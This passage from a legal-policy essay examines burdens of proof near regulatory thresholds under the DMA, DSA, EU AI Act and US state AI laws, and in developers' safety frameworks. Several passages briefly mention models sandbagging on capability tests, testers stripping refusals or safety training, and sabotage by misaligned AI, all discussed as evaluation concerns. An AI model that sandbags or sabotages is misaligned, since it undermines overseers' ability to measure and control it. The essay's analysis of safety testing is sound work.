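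ByteDance's reading better explains why there is an investigation at all, since little would be left to investigate if a company had to nearly prove its case first. But the word "manifestly" is hard to reconcile with requiring only prima facie evidence. The judges asked whether the two tests would lead to the same result anyway, and the Wolters Kluwer piece also doubts that separating them would make the standard much easier to meet.

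The parties also disputed, in effect, who should bear the risk of mistakes. According to Courthouse News, ByteDance warned that a law meant for entrenched companies would also catch fast-growing challengers. The Commission answered that TikTok's growth was the reason to act, because the law was meant to stop platforms before they became untouchable. A high standard for rebuttals is justified if designating a gatekeeper too late does much more harm than burdening a challenger. ByteDance's argument assumes that burdening a challenger also does serious harm, because the extra duties may protect its larger competitors.

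On 15 October 2026 Advocate General Andrea Biondi, whose role is to give the judges an independent opinion before they rule, advised the Court to dismiss the appeal. *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026) quotes the main passages on the standard of proof. Biondi called the word "exceptionally" in the General Court's judgment "unfortunate" but kept that court's standard. He wrote that a company's arguments against the presumption must be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses".

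This wording favours the stricter reading. An argument that leaves a 40 percent chance that the company is not a gatekeeper probably has a weakness that an official can identify. The wording still does not require final proof, since an investigation may reveal weaknesses that were not easy to see.

Biondi sided with ByteDance on one point. Under Article 3(5), the Commission "may" open an investigation when a company meets the standard, and the Commission had argued that this wording left it a choice. In Biondi's view, the Commission cannot reject arguments that meet the standard without investigating, so a company that passes the preliminary test would have a right to an investigation.

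Schrepel objects that the standard has no basis in competition law. He searched 1,061 judgments and found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" only in the ruling under appeal. In an ordinary abuse-of-dominance case, the authority carries the burden of proving the infringement, and the company may present new evidence to the General Court. Biondi's reading of the DMA reverses both rules. Verfassungsblog (2024) made the related criticism that the 2024 judgment limits the rights of defence.

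The comparison is a fair description but a weaker reason for changing the standard. A finding of abuse means that a company has broken the law, whereas a designation only subjects it to extra duties, with fines only if it breaches them. A wrongful designation is harmful, but less so than a wrongful finding of abuse, and this difference can justify a lighter burden on the authority.

Biondi's opinion does not bind the Court and covers only part of ByteDance's case. The judges follow such opinions in about four out of five cases, according to *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The judges had not ruled when Schrepel wrote on 19 October, and Reuters expected a judgment in the coming months.

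### The services that escaped designation

Other companies have rebutted the presumptions. The Commission's first round of designations, in September 2023, covered 22 services run by six companies, including TikTok. Wolters Kluwer describes the outcome for several other services whose owners contested the presumption.

| Service | How the Commission handled the rebuttal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung's internet browser | Accepted it without an investigation | Not designated |
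| Apple's iMessage | Opened a market investigation | Not designated |
| Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service | Opened a market investigation | Not designated; the browser company Opera has prompted a court challenge |
| ByteDance's TikTok | Rejected it without an investigation | Designated |

According to the commentary, every company that went through an investigation avoided designation for the service in question. The cases are few, but they suggest that the preliminary test has largely determined the outcomes. The Commission seems to have investigated only when the company already had a strong argument, so the burden of persuasion in the investigation has rarely mattered.

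If the preliminary standard were lower, more companies would obtain investigations, and more of those investigations would end in doubt. The Commission's position that the company carries the burden throughout would then decide those cases, so ByteDance could win its argument about the standard and still be a gatekeeper.

The Samsung decision also shows that an agency need not investigate when a presumption is clearly wrong. The Commission told the Court of Justice that it had skipped the investigation in cases where the rebuttal was particularly clear and should be accepted. An agency that regulates AI could do the same if, for instance, a developer showed that the agency had tested the wrong model.

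### Zalando and the missing user count

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on illegal content and consumer protection online, also uses a threshold of 45 million users, but not as a presumption. As Mason Hayes & Curran explains in *EU General Court Issues Judgments on the Digital Services Act*, the Commission designates a "very large online platform" on the basis of at least 45 million average monthly active recipients in the EU over six months. Because the user count is itself the legal test, a company above the threshold cannot avoid designation by showing that its platform is less risky than its size suggests, which gives it a strong reason to dispute the count.

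Zalando sells fashion and beauty products itself and lets other sellers offer theirs through a Partner Programme. The Commission counted more than 83 million users and designated Zalando in April 2023, but Zalando put the relevant number at about 30 million.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025) summarises the judgment of 3 September 2025, in which the General Court agreed with Zalando that only the Partner Programme made it an online platform under the DSA. So only people who had been exposed to information from partner sellers counted, and the dispute was about how many of the 83 million had been exposed to it.

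According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Zalando reached its estimate of about 30.8 million by multiplying 83.3 million by 37 percent, the Partner Programme's share of the value of sales. But the court held that exposure to the information is enough to make someone an active recipient, even if they buy nothing. Someone who looked at a partner's shoes and then bought a coat from Zalando itself would count.

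Suppose each product a visitor views has a 37 percent chance of coming from a partner, independently of the others. A visitor who views two products then has a 1 − 0.63², or about 60 percent, chance of seeing at least one from a partner. If every visitor viewed two products, about 50 million people would have seen a partner's product, which is over the threshold. The true number could be lower, because real shoppers do not choose at random and some keep to one brand, but the sales figure probably still understated exposure by a wide margin.

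Zalando had 83 million users, and nobody had a more accurate count of those who had seen information from its partners. To get below the 45 million threshold, Zalando needed to show that about 46 percent of its users had seen none, but it could not tell which users those were. Certain products sold by both Zalando and its partners shared a single page with the same text and images, and customers learned who the seller was only after choosing details such as the size. Because Zalando could not separate the two groups, the court held that the Commission could treat all 83 million users as exposed to partner information.

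That total was a legal assumption, not necessarily anyone's best estimate. *Presumption of Exposure to Third-Party Content*, by the law firm Gouache, describes it as a presumption of exposure. Once the Commission had established that people used the site, it could take their exposure as true because Zalando had no evidence to separate users who had been exposed from those who had not. It makes little difference here which burden Zalando failed to meet. A sales figure is weak evidence of what users saw, so it would probably fail the sufficiency test and would certainly not persuade a decision-maker who was in doubt.

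The usual justification for holding missing evidence against a party does not fit this case well, because Zalando could not withhold data it did not have. A better justification is that Zalando, not the Commission, designed the website and decided what to record. The rule also gives companies a reason to keep useful records. It is harsher where no record could have separated the users, as may be true of people who saw only the shared product pages.

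Zalando appealed to the Court of Justice on 13 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*. The company says the General Court interpreted third-party content too broadly. Brandstätter (2025), in *Zalando to argue EU court used ‘flawed definition’ in DSA ruling*, expected it to raise the burden of proof as well. Council of the European Union documents still listed the appeal as pending in March 2026.

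The 100-task test could raise similar doubts about what to count. Suppose the law counts only tasks that the model completes without human help. The developer reports 62 completed tasks and says its staff helped with some of them, but it kept no record of which. Under the approach in *Zalando*, all 62 count and the model is over the threshold. If the developer had recorded that staff helped with 15, the score would be 47. Running 1,000 tasks instead of 100 would not resolve the doubt without better records.

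## Who must prove what under current AI laws

The EU's 2024 AI Act bases a presumption on the amount of computation a company uses to train a model. The Act covers general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, and places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which broadly means a risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. The provider, usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market, must evaluate such a model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. American state laws also use a compute figure, but the state must prove a violation in court.

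### Two inferences from one figure

Article 51 of the Act connects training compute with systemic risk in two steps:

```
training compute above 10^25 operations
    -> high-impact capabilities
        -> systemic risk
```

The EU AI Act starts with an express presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an official copy of the text as amended in July 2026, still uses this threshold. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models.

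In the second step, Article 51 classifies a model with high-impact capabilities as a model with systemic risk, but Article 52 lets the provider argue that its model is an exception. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, calls this step a presumption too.

The compute threshold dates from 2023, and many more models now reach it. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. An industry submission, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, asked for a threshold of 10^26 and the option to use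 capability tests instead.

As ordinary models cross the threshold, crossing it becomes weaker evidence that a model is among the most advanced. The presumption still has the same legal force, so the provider's chance to rebut it matters more each year.

### What a provider can contest

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model passes the compute threshold, or after learning that it will. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) direct providers to estimate the compute before the main training run begins. Since a provider presents its rebuttal with the notification, it may have to argue its case before the model exists.

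Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate" that the model, although it meets the requirement, exceptionally presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. Read literally, this wording allows a challenge only to the second step, but the guidelines also allow a challenge to the first. Under the Act, systemic risks are specific to high-impact capabilities, so a provider that shows its model lacks those capabilities has also shown that the model presents no systemic risk.

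A challenge to the second step alone will rarely succeed. The European Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason to exempt a model. The provider of a model that matches the best in the world would need to identify some other characteristic that prevents large-scale harm, and the guidelines give no example of one.

Under the guidelines, a provider challenging the first step should submit whatever it knows about the model's capabilities when it notifies, including benchmark results or forecasts of them based on how ability has grown with scale. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, size, training data and techniques, expected use of tools, and the length of text it can handle. As with user numbers under the DMA, it matters how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider whose model was trained with 1.1 × 10^25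 operations starts in a better position than one whose model was trained with 10^26.

### How convincing the arguments must be

Both the DMA and the AI Act refer to a company using "sufficiently substantiated arguments" to show that it is "exceptionally" outside the rule, but they differ in what happens after the company presents them.

| Text | What the company's arguments must do | What success brings |
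|---|---|---|
| DMA, Article 3(5) | Manifestly call the presumptions into question | Possibly a market investigation |
| AI Act, Article 52 | Demonstrate that the model presents no systemic risks | The model escapes classification |
| Commission's guidelines on the AI Act | Manifestly call into question the presumption of high-impact capabilities | The model escapes classification |

The Commission's guidelines brought back the word "manifestly", which does not appear in Article 52, along with the DMA's phrase about the provider's "burden of adducing evidence". The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

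The borrowed standard fits the AI Act awkwardly. In ByteDance's case it governed access to an investigation, a stage that Article 52 lacks. If a provider only had to call the presumption into question, it could escape the duties while it was still unclear whether its model posed systemic risk. The Act requires the provider to demonstrate the absence of systemic risk, and that wording better supports a reading under which the duties still apply if doubt remains.

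Article 52(3) requires the Commission to reject arguments that are "not sufficiently substantiated" where the provider "was not able to demonstrate" that the model presents no systemic risks. A lawyer could read these as two separate conditions, the first resembling a burden of production and the second a burden of persuasion. On that reading, a provider with good evidence that falls short of proof would meet the first burden but not the second, and the Commission would have no express duty to reject its arguments.

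A provider that contests its model's classification probably carries the burden of persuasion, so it would lose if the evidence were evenly balanced. The European Commission treats the model as classified from the moment it meets the condition. Filing arguments does not suspend the extra duties, which end only when the provider learns that its arguments have succeeded. This allocation of the burden is an inference from the text, not a court's ruling, and neither the Act nor the guidelines give a numerical standard.

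Providers do get a procedural protection that ByteDance did not have. Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send it a draft of the decision, give it access to the file and let it respond. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the provider must notify the Commission again when the facts behind that decision change substantially, and the Commission may then reverse its decision.

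### Thirty percent either way

The compute figure is itself an estimate. For many large language models, the guidelines permit a simple approximation:

```
training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
```

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold.

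Whether a model crosses the threshold can then depend on which computation the provider counts. The European Commission counts the computation used to generate private training data, even data the provider later discards. If generating that data took another 1.5 × 10^24 operations, the total would be 1.05 × 10^25, over the threshold. Providers need not count testing, failed experiments, or the training of a larger model whose output they use to train a smaller one (distillation).

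The guidelines allow a provider to use any estimation method it honestly judges accurate to within 30 percent of the figure it reports. If a provider reports 9 × 10^24, the true value could therefore be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. Any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 is consistent with a true value on either side of the threshold.

The Commission sets no guard band. A provider must notify if its estimate exceeds 10^25 and must otherwise keep monitoring its compute. In OIML's terms, this is simple acceptance with a loose cap on uncertainty. A provider might estimate 1.1 × 10^25 from its chip usage and 9 × 10^24 from the formula. Either figure could be within the permitted error, and the provider may choose the method. The main constraints are that it must judge the estimate accurate and should document its assumptions.

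If the provider does not notify and the Commission later disputes the compute figure, the Commission would probably have to prove that compute exceeded the threshold before the presumption could apply. Its evidence would come from the provider's own records, so access to them is important.

### Above the line with a score of 48

Suppose a model took 2 × 10^25 operations to train, which is clearly above the compute threshold even if that figure is off by 30 percent. The model completes 48 of the 100 dangerous tasks, and experts consider a model dangerous if it can complete more than half of the whole class of such tasks. Under the earlier assumptions, the probability that this model is dangerous by that standard is about 35 percent.

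Article 51 of the EU AI Act compares a model with the most advanced models, so a provider that files a score and argues that its model is probably safe has not answered the question. The European Commission says in its guidelines that the level of ability used for this comparison will change over time.

If the leading models score around 85 on the same kind of test, a score of 48 is good evidence that this model is well behind them, at least on dangerous tasks. The provider would still need results from other fields, because a model can do poorly on one class of tasks and match the leaders on others.

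The case is much closer if the leading model scores 55 on its own random draw of 100 tasks. The probability that the provider's model is less able is then about 84 percent, accounting only for sampling error. That would satisfy "more likely than not", but not a standard of 95 percent. A small deficit may not help the provider, since a model only slightly behind the leaders could still count as matching them.

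The provider also has to explain why the score was 48. If the model completed 63 tasks once testers disabled its trained refusals, the lower score would depend on a safeguard. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a ground for escaping classification, so 63 would probably be the relevant figure.

In this case the provider must produce the evidence and, if the reading above is right, persuade the Commission. The extra duties apply if the comparison remains in doubt.

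### Below the line with a score of 52

Suppose a smaller model took 5 × 10^24 operations to train, half the threshold. Its developer distilled it from a larger model, so it is unusually capable for its size. It completes 52 of the 100 tasks, which gives it about a 65 percent probability of exceeding the danger level.

No presumption applies. Under the guidelines, the duty to notify currently arises only from the compute threshold or, for a company that modifies someone else's advanced model, from a related compute figure. The developer's score therefore creates no duty under the guidelines to notify the Commission. Article 52(1) is worded more broadly, since it requires notification whenever a model has high-impact capabilities, but the Commission's narrower reading gives developers a clear rule.

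The Commission can designate the model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. To designate the model, the Commission must find that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A Commission question-and-answer page lists capability evaluations, number of users, scalability and access to tools among the criteria.

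The Commission would have to produce the evidence, persuade itself that the criteria are met, and give reasons that would hold up in court. This is also an inference from the absence of any presumption against the developer. EU judges usually allow the Commission some latitude in complex technical assessments, so a court might uphold a designation it would not have made itself.

A score above the danger level would not be enough by itself to classify the model. If the leading models score 85, a score of 52 suggests that this model is less capable than they are. The Commission might instead rely on the model's impact, for instance if millions of people use it with powerful software tools. A dangerous model with modest general abilities and few users could go unclassified.

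| | Compute 2 × 10^25, score 48 | Compute 5 × 10^24, score 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must produce evidence on capability | Provider | Commission |
| Who must persuade | Provider | Commission |
| Result if doubt remains | Classified | Not classified |
| When the extra duties begin | When the model meets the threshold | When the Commission tells the provider of the designation |

The model with a danger score of 48 is more likely to carry the extra duties than the one with a score of 52, because the compute threshold puts the burden of persuasion on the first model's developer. In a close case, that burden can matter more than the four-point difference in scores.

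A designated provider may ask for reassessment after six months, but only with objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. For example, it could argue that newer models have overtaken its own. If it wanted to use a test that predates the decision to argue that the designation was wrong from the start, it would have to go to court.

Article 52 offers this reassessment only to providers whose models the Commission designated under the Annex XIII criteria. A provider whose model exceeded the compute threshold, and whose arguments the Commission rejected, has no express right to it. This is odd, because that provider's model can fall behind the most capable models just as quickly.

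### Demanding the evidence

The European Commission can obtain evidence that a developer has not volunteered. Under Article 91, it may demand documents and other information needed to check compliance. If the information is insufficient, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, may test the model under Article 92. The Commission may also appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

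These powers are easier to use on the first model than on the second. Article 92 allows testing to investigate systemic risks, but only for "models with systemic risk", and the second model does not yet count as one. It also allows testing to assess whether the provider has complied with the Act. Officials could perhaps rely on this ground to check whether the provider should have notified them, but the guidelines describe that duty narrowly, which weakens the argument. A provider could also reasonably object that this is circular, because the Commission would be using the power to test the model to establish that it has that power.

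The AI Office's powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August and notes that providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their extra duties, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. It describes one set of requests about safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring, and another to more than 30 companies about copyright and summaries of training data.

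The Commission was still reviewing replies in October. A request does not establish that a company has broken the law (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026).

An Article 91 request creates a duty to produce evidence, but that duty differs from a burden of production. A provider that ignores the request, or refuses access for an Article 92 test, risks a fine. Unlike the Product Liability Directive, these articles do not create a presumption against a company that withholds evidence. The Commission could draw its own conclusion from a refusal, but it would need to justify that conclusion.

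### A fine is a separate question

Classification determines which duties apply. A fine also requires a finding that the provider intentionally or negligently broke one of those duties or obstructed the Commission. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher.

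The procedure also places more of the work on the Commission. According to the preamble to its implementing regulation, the Commission must notify the provider of its preliminary findings, then let the provider respond and submit evidence. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine the Commission imposes.

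Article 101 does not explicitly assign the burden of persuasion. The burden most likely rests with the Commission, which has to "find" both the infringement and the fault. In competition cases, EU courts give a company the benefit of the doubt about whether it committed an infringement that carries a fine, and they would have good reason to do the same under Article 101.

If the provider of the first model failed to assess the model's risks while waiting for an answer to its rebuttal, and the Commission then rejects the rebuttal, the model was subject to the duties all along. The Commission would still have to prove what the provider failed to do and that it was at least negligent. Negligence would be easy to show here, because the guidelines state that a rebuttal does not suspend the duties, but harder to show against a provider that honestly estimated its compute at 9 × 10^24 and later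 learned that the true figure was 1.1 × 10^25.

It is less clear whether the provider could argue again in the fine proceedings that its model lacked high-impact capabilities. Article 52 ties that argument to the notification. But if the provider could not reopen the issue, the penalty would rest partly on a presumption it had failed to rebut. A court would have to decide whether the right to be heard permits that.

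The second provider is safer. Its extra duties begin only when it learns of the designation, so the Commission could not fine it for failing to meet them earlier.

Once the duties apply, a provider can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to show compliance. Under the guidelines, this is a straightforward way to do so, and the Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the code. The guidelines distinguish following the code from complying with harmonised standards, which are official technical standards that create a presumption of conformity with the corresponding duties. Following the code is therefore evidence in the provider's favour but does not create that presumption. Providers that do not follow the code must explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for example by comparing them with the code.

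### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material changes. The heaviest duties fall on a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Both models in the EU example are far below the compute threshold, so neither would create duties for its developer under SB 53.

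The statute has no rebuttal procedure. As with Zalando's user count, a developer above the line can dispute only the figure.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of the risks from using models internally. If it redacts a published document to protect trade secrets or security, it must keep the unredacted version for five years.

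These duties produce summaries, which may give the score of 48 without the other records that belong in a complete filing. The state would have to obtain those records by other means.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 does not assign the burden of persuasion in such a suit, so the default rule in California's Evidence Code applies. Each party must prove the facts essential to its claim or defence, normally by a preponderance of the evidence, so the Attorney General would have to prove the violation. The code also defines "burden of proof" separately from the burden of producing evidence, so the ambiguity over that term in *Greenwich Collieries* should not arise.

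The parties in such a case would usually dispute more than the model's ability. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to add safeguards if a model can complete more than half of a class of dangerous tasks. Its new model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, scores 50 out of 100, and the developer releases it without the added safeguards. SB 53 sets no danger level of its own, so the Attorney General would have to prove that the developer failed to comply with its framework. If the score were the only evidence, the probability that the model exceeded the developer's threshold would be 0.5 on the earlier assumptions, and the state would lose.

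The result could change if the developer had promised to apply safeguards whenever it could not rule out the ability. The Attorney General would then need to prove only that the developer could not rule it out, and a score of 50 would be strong evidence of that.

The developer might also have announced that the model was "below the threshold". SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The state would have to prove that the statement was false or misleading. The developer would probably have to prove that the exception applied, because it would be using the exception as a defence, but a court could require the state to disprove good faith. The developer would be much safer saying that the result was "too close to call".

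SB 53 expressly assigns the burden of proof in one kind of case, when an employee claims that a developer retaliated against them for reporting a danger. The employee must first prove, by a preponderance of the evidence, that the protected report contributed to the developer's action. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. As in *Transportation Management*, the parties must prove different facts, but here the developer must meet a higher standard than the employee. California's legislators knew how to put a burden of persuasion on developers, but they did not do so for disputes about a model's capabilities.

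### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court might then have had to decide directly whether a model scoring near a danger level was too risky to release, and the state would presumably have had to prove that it was.

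Later amendments brought the law close to California's. It uses the same compute and revenue thresholds, and large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees the disclosures. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As the party bringing the case, the Attorney General would ordinarily have to prove the violation.

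The same default would apply if Illinois sued for a penalty under its SB 315. The records a developer must create may make the case easier to prove, and a missing record may itself be a violation, but neither requires the developer to prove that its model is below a danger level.

### What a certificate could change

California's SB 813 was signed in September 2026. An early version, from 2025, would have given the developer of a model certified by an outside body an affirmative defence in suits for personal injury or property damage. An affirmative defence defeats a claim even if the plaintiff proves everything the claim requires, but the defendant normally has to prove the defence.

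Suppose a certified model helps someone carry out an attack, and a victim sues its developer for negligence. The certifier had approved the model after it scored 48, but it scored 52 on a later test. The certificate's effect would depend on the statute's wording.

| Legal effect of the certificate | What the developer gains |
|---|---|
| Affirmative defence | It wins by proving that the model was certified, even if the victim could prove negligence |
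| Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, following Thayer | The victim must offer some contrary evidence, such as the later test |
| Ordinary evidence | The court weighs the certificate with everything else |

A presumption that shifts the burden of persuasion, as Morgan proposed, would add little in a negligence suit, because the victim already has to persuade the court that the developer was negligent. The important choice is whether to treat a certificate as a complete defence or as evidence that the victim can rebut. Unless the signed statute expressly provides otherwise, a certificate would ordinarily be only evidence of care.

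The affirmative defence in the 2025 version applied to claims for injury and damage, so it would not have covered a dispute about a close score if the Attorney General sued a developer under SB 53 for breaking its own framework. The certificate might still help to show that the developer acted in good faith when it described the model as below the threshold.

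## Developers' own rules for results near a capability threshold

Developers make most decisions about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and New York will from January 2027, but each company chooses its own thresholds and decides what to do when its test results are inconclusive.

### Rule in and rule out

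A company can promise to add safeguards once the evidence shows that a model has a dangerous ability. This is a rule-in rule. It can instead promise to add them unless the evidence shows that the model lacks the ability, which is a rule-out rule. With P as the probability that the model is over the threshold and s as the standard of proof, the two rules are:

```
Rule in:   safeguards apply if      P > s
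Rule out:  safeguards apply unless  1 − P > s
```

A company applying its own policy has no opponent, so the burden of persuasion rests on a claim instead of a party. Under a rule-in test, the claim that the model is over the threshold must meet the standard of proof. Under a rule-out test, the claim that the model is below the threshold must meet it, so the safeguards apply if the evidence leaves the company unsure.

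The model that completed 48 of the 100 dangerous tasks is about 65 percent likely to be under the threshold. At a standard of 0.75, a company with a rule-out rule adds safeguards and a company with a rule-in rule does not, even if the two companies agree completely about what the model can do.

### Why a low score proves less than a high one

A rule that requires ruling out a capability is harder to satisfy than the symmetrical formulas suggest, because failing a task is weaker evidence of inability than completing it is of ability. A model may fail only because of weak elicitation, a refusal or sandbagging.

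Suppose a model is equally likely to be over or under the threshold before it takes a test that gives either a high or a low result. The test gives a high result for 5 percent of models under the threshold. For models over the threshold, it gives a high result 60 percent of the time with ordinary elicitation and 90 percent of the time with thorough elicitation.

| Elicitation | Probability of being over after a high result | Probability of being over after a low result |
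|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92% | 30% |
| Thorough | 95% | 10% |

Under a standard of proof of 75 percent, a high result is enough to show that the model has the ability, even with ordinary elicitation. A low result from the same test leaves a 30 percent chance that the model is over the threshold, so it does not rule the ability out. Better elicitation hardly changes the value of a high result but makes a low one much more convincing.

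OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. OpenAI therefore aims to test a version that almost never refuses, with the most capable settings and the best available supporting software. If a model is sandbagging, testers must either overcome this or use a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored.

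Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some evaluations in the first year of its policy left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of substantially underestimating its models' capabilities was low.

High scores have a different weakness. They show ability only at the tasks in the test. When it announced a new version of its policy in February, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either, because answering questions about biology is easier than making a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more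 powerful models are available by the time they end.

### Anthropic's rule-out rule

Of the major developers, Anthropic adopted the clearest rule for ruling out that a model had reached a capability threshold. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which applied until February 2026, the company first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested fully. A model met this test if its gain was equivalent to at least four times as much training compute, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. If neither condition applied, Anthropic normally did no further testing, and the earlier finding carried over to the new model, much as a presumption would.

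A model that needed full testing had to be unlikely to reach any relevant threshold, barring surprising advances in widely accessible techniques for improving it after training. Anthropic set itself four requirements for showing this:

- a compelling case that it had identified the main ways someone could misuse the model
- tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills
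- proof that realistic attackers could not draw out the ability, including by removing the model's safety training
- informal forecasts of how far its results might improve before the next round of tests

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the evidence was sufficient. If it was not, the company would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Anthropic said in a footnote that there might be a substantial period in which it could not show that a model was close to a threshold but still could not rule the risk out.

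For the automation of AI research, the policy allowed a shortcut. If a model could not carry out a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours, that was enough to rule out the harder ability to replace an entry-level researcher. The shortcut is useful only while models fail the easier tasks. In February 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the research threshold, but said that confidently ruling out that a model had reached it was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Anthropic still published a report on the model's sabotage risks, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

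### What the February 2026 rewrite changed

Anthropic replaced this policy on 24 February 2026, partly because of what it called a "zone of ambiguity", where a model had clearly approached a threshold but nobody could tell whether the model had passed it. Anthropic had applied the safeguards in such cases, but because it was uncertain, it had only a weak argument for asking governments and competitors to act. It also thought the safeguards for more advanced models might be impossible for one company to implement alone.

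Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For the industry, it recommends that a developer whose model crosses a threshold make a "strong argument" that the model will not lead to a specified kind of catastrophic harm. The developer still carries the burden of persuasion, but it now has to show that the danger is contained, and it can rely on safeguards to do so. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to show that the model lacked the ability. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations unconditionally.

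Version 3.4 has no general rule that a model counts as over a threshold when it is unclear whether the model has crossed it. The effect of doubt depends on how each threshold is worded.

| Threshold | What must be true | Likely effect of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | The model can significantly help people with basic technical training | Unclear |
| Sabotage by misaligned AI | It is plausible that the model could carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe | The threshold is met |
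| Automated research | Anthropic determines that models could replace its research staff, or that AI progress has doubled in pace and automation is a plausible cause | The threshold is not met if the doubt is about replacing staff or the pace of progress, but is met if it is only about the cause |

A threshold that is met whenever the capability is plausible has much the same effect as a rule-out rule, because a company has to rule out the capability to stay below the threshold.

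Anthropic also promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make the strong argument, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model. It therefore has no duty to delay if it is unsure about a competitor's progress. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but at its own discretion.

Outside opinion on the rewrite differs. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, considers it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company would not follow in practice. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The two views are compatible, because an honest statement that a company may proceed despite doubt is more useful than a false promise to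 stop, but people who relied on the promise have still lost something.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

As written, OpenAI's framework is a rule-in rule, because it requires safeguards for models that "reach" one of two levels, High or Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a qualitatively new one. Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests, having set in advance the score on each that would indicate the model may have reached a level. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper research, such as expert testing or laboratory studies. The group considers all the available evidence, including how reliable the tests were.

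The framework does not specify what the group should conclude if it is still unsure after that research. But once a model has reached High, the group should recommend release only if it is "confident" that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, so doubt at that stage counts against release. "Confident" could mean a probability of 0.7 or 0.99, and AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the sections on safeguards for not giving a level of assurance. It concludes that the framework is not much of a commitment.

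OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

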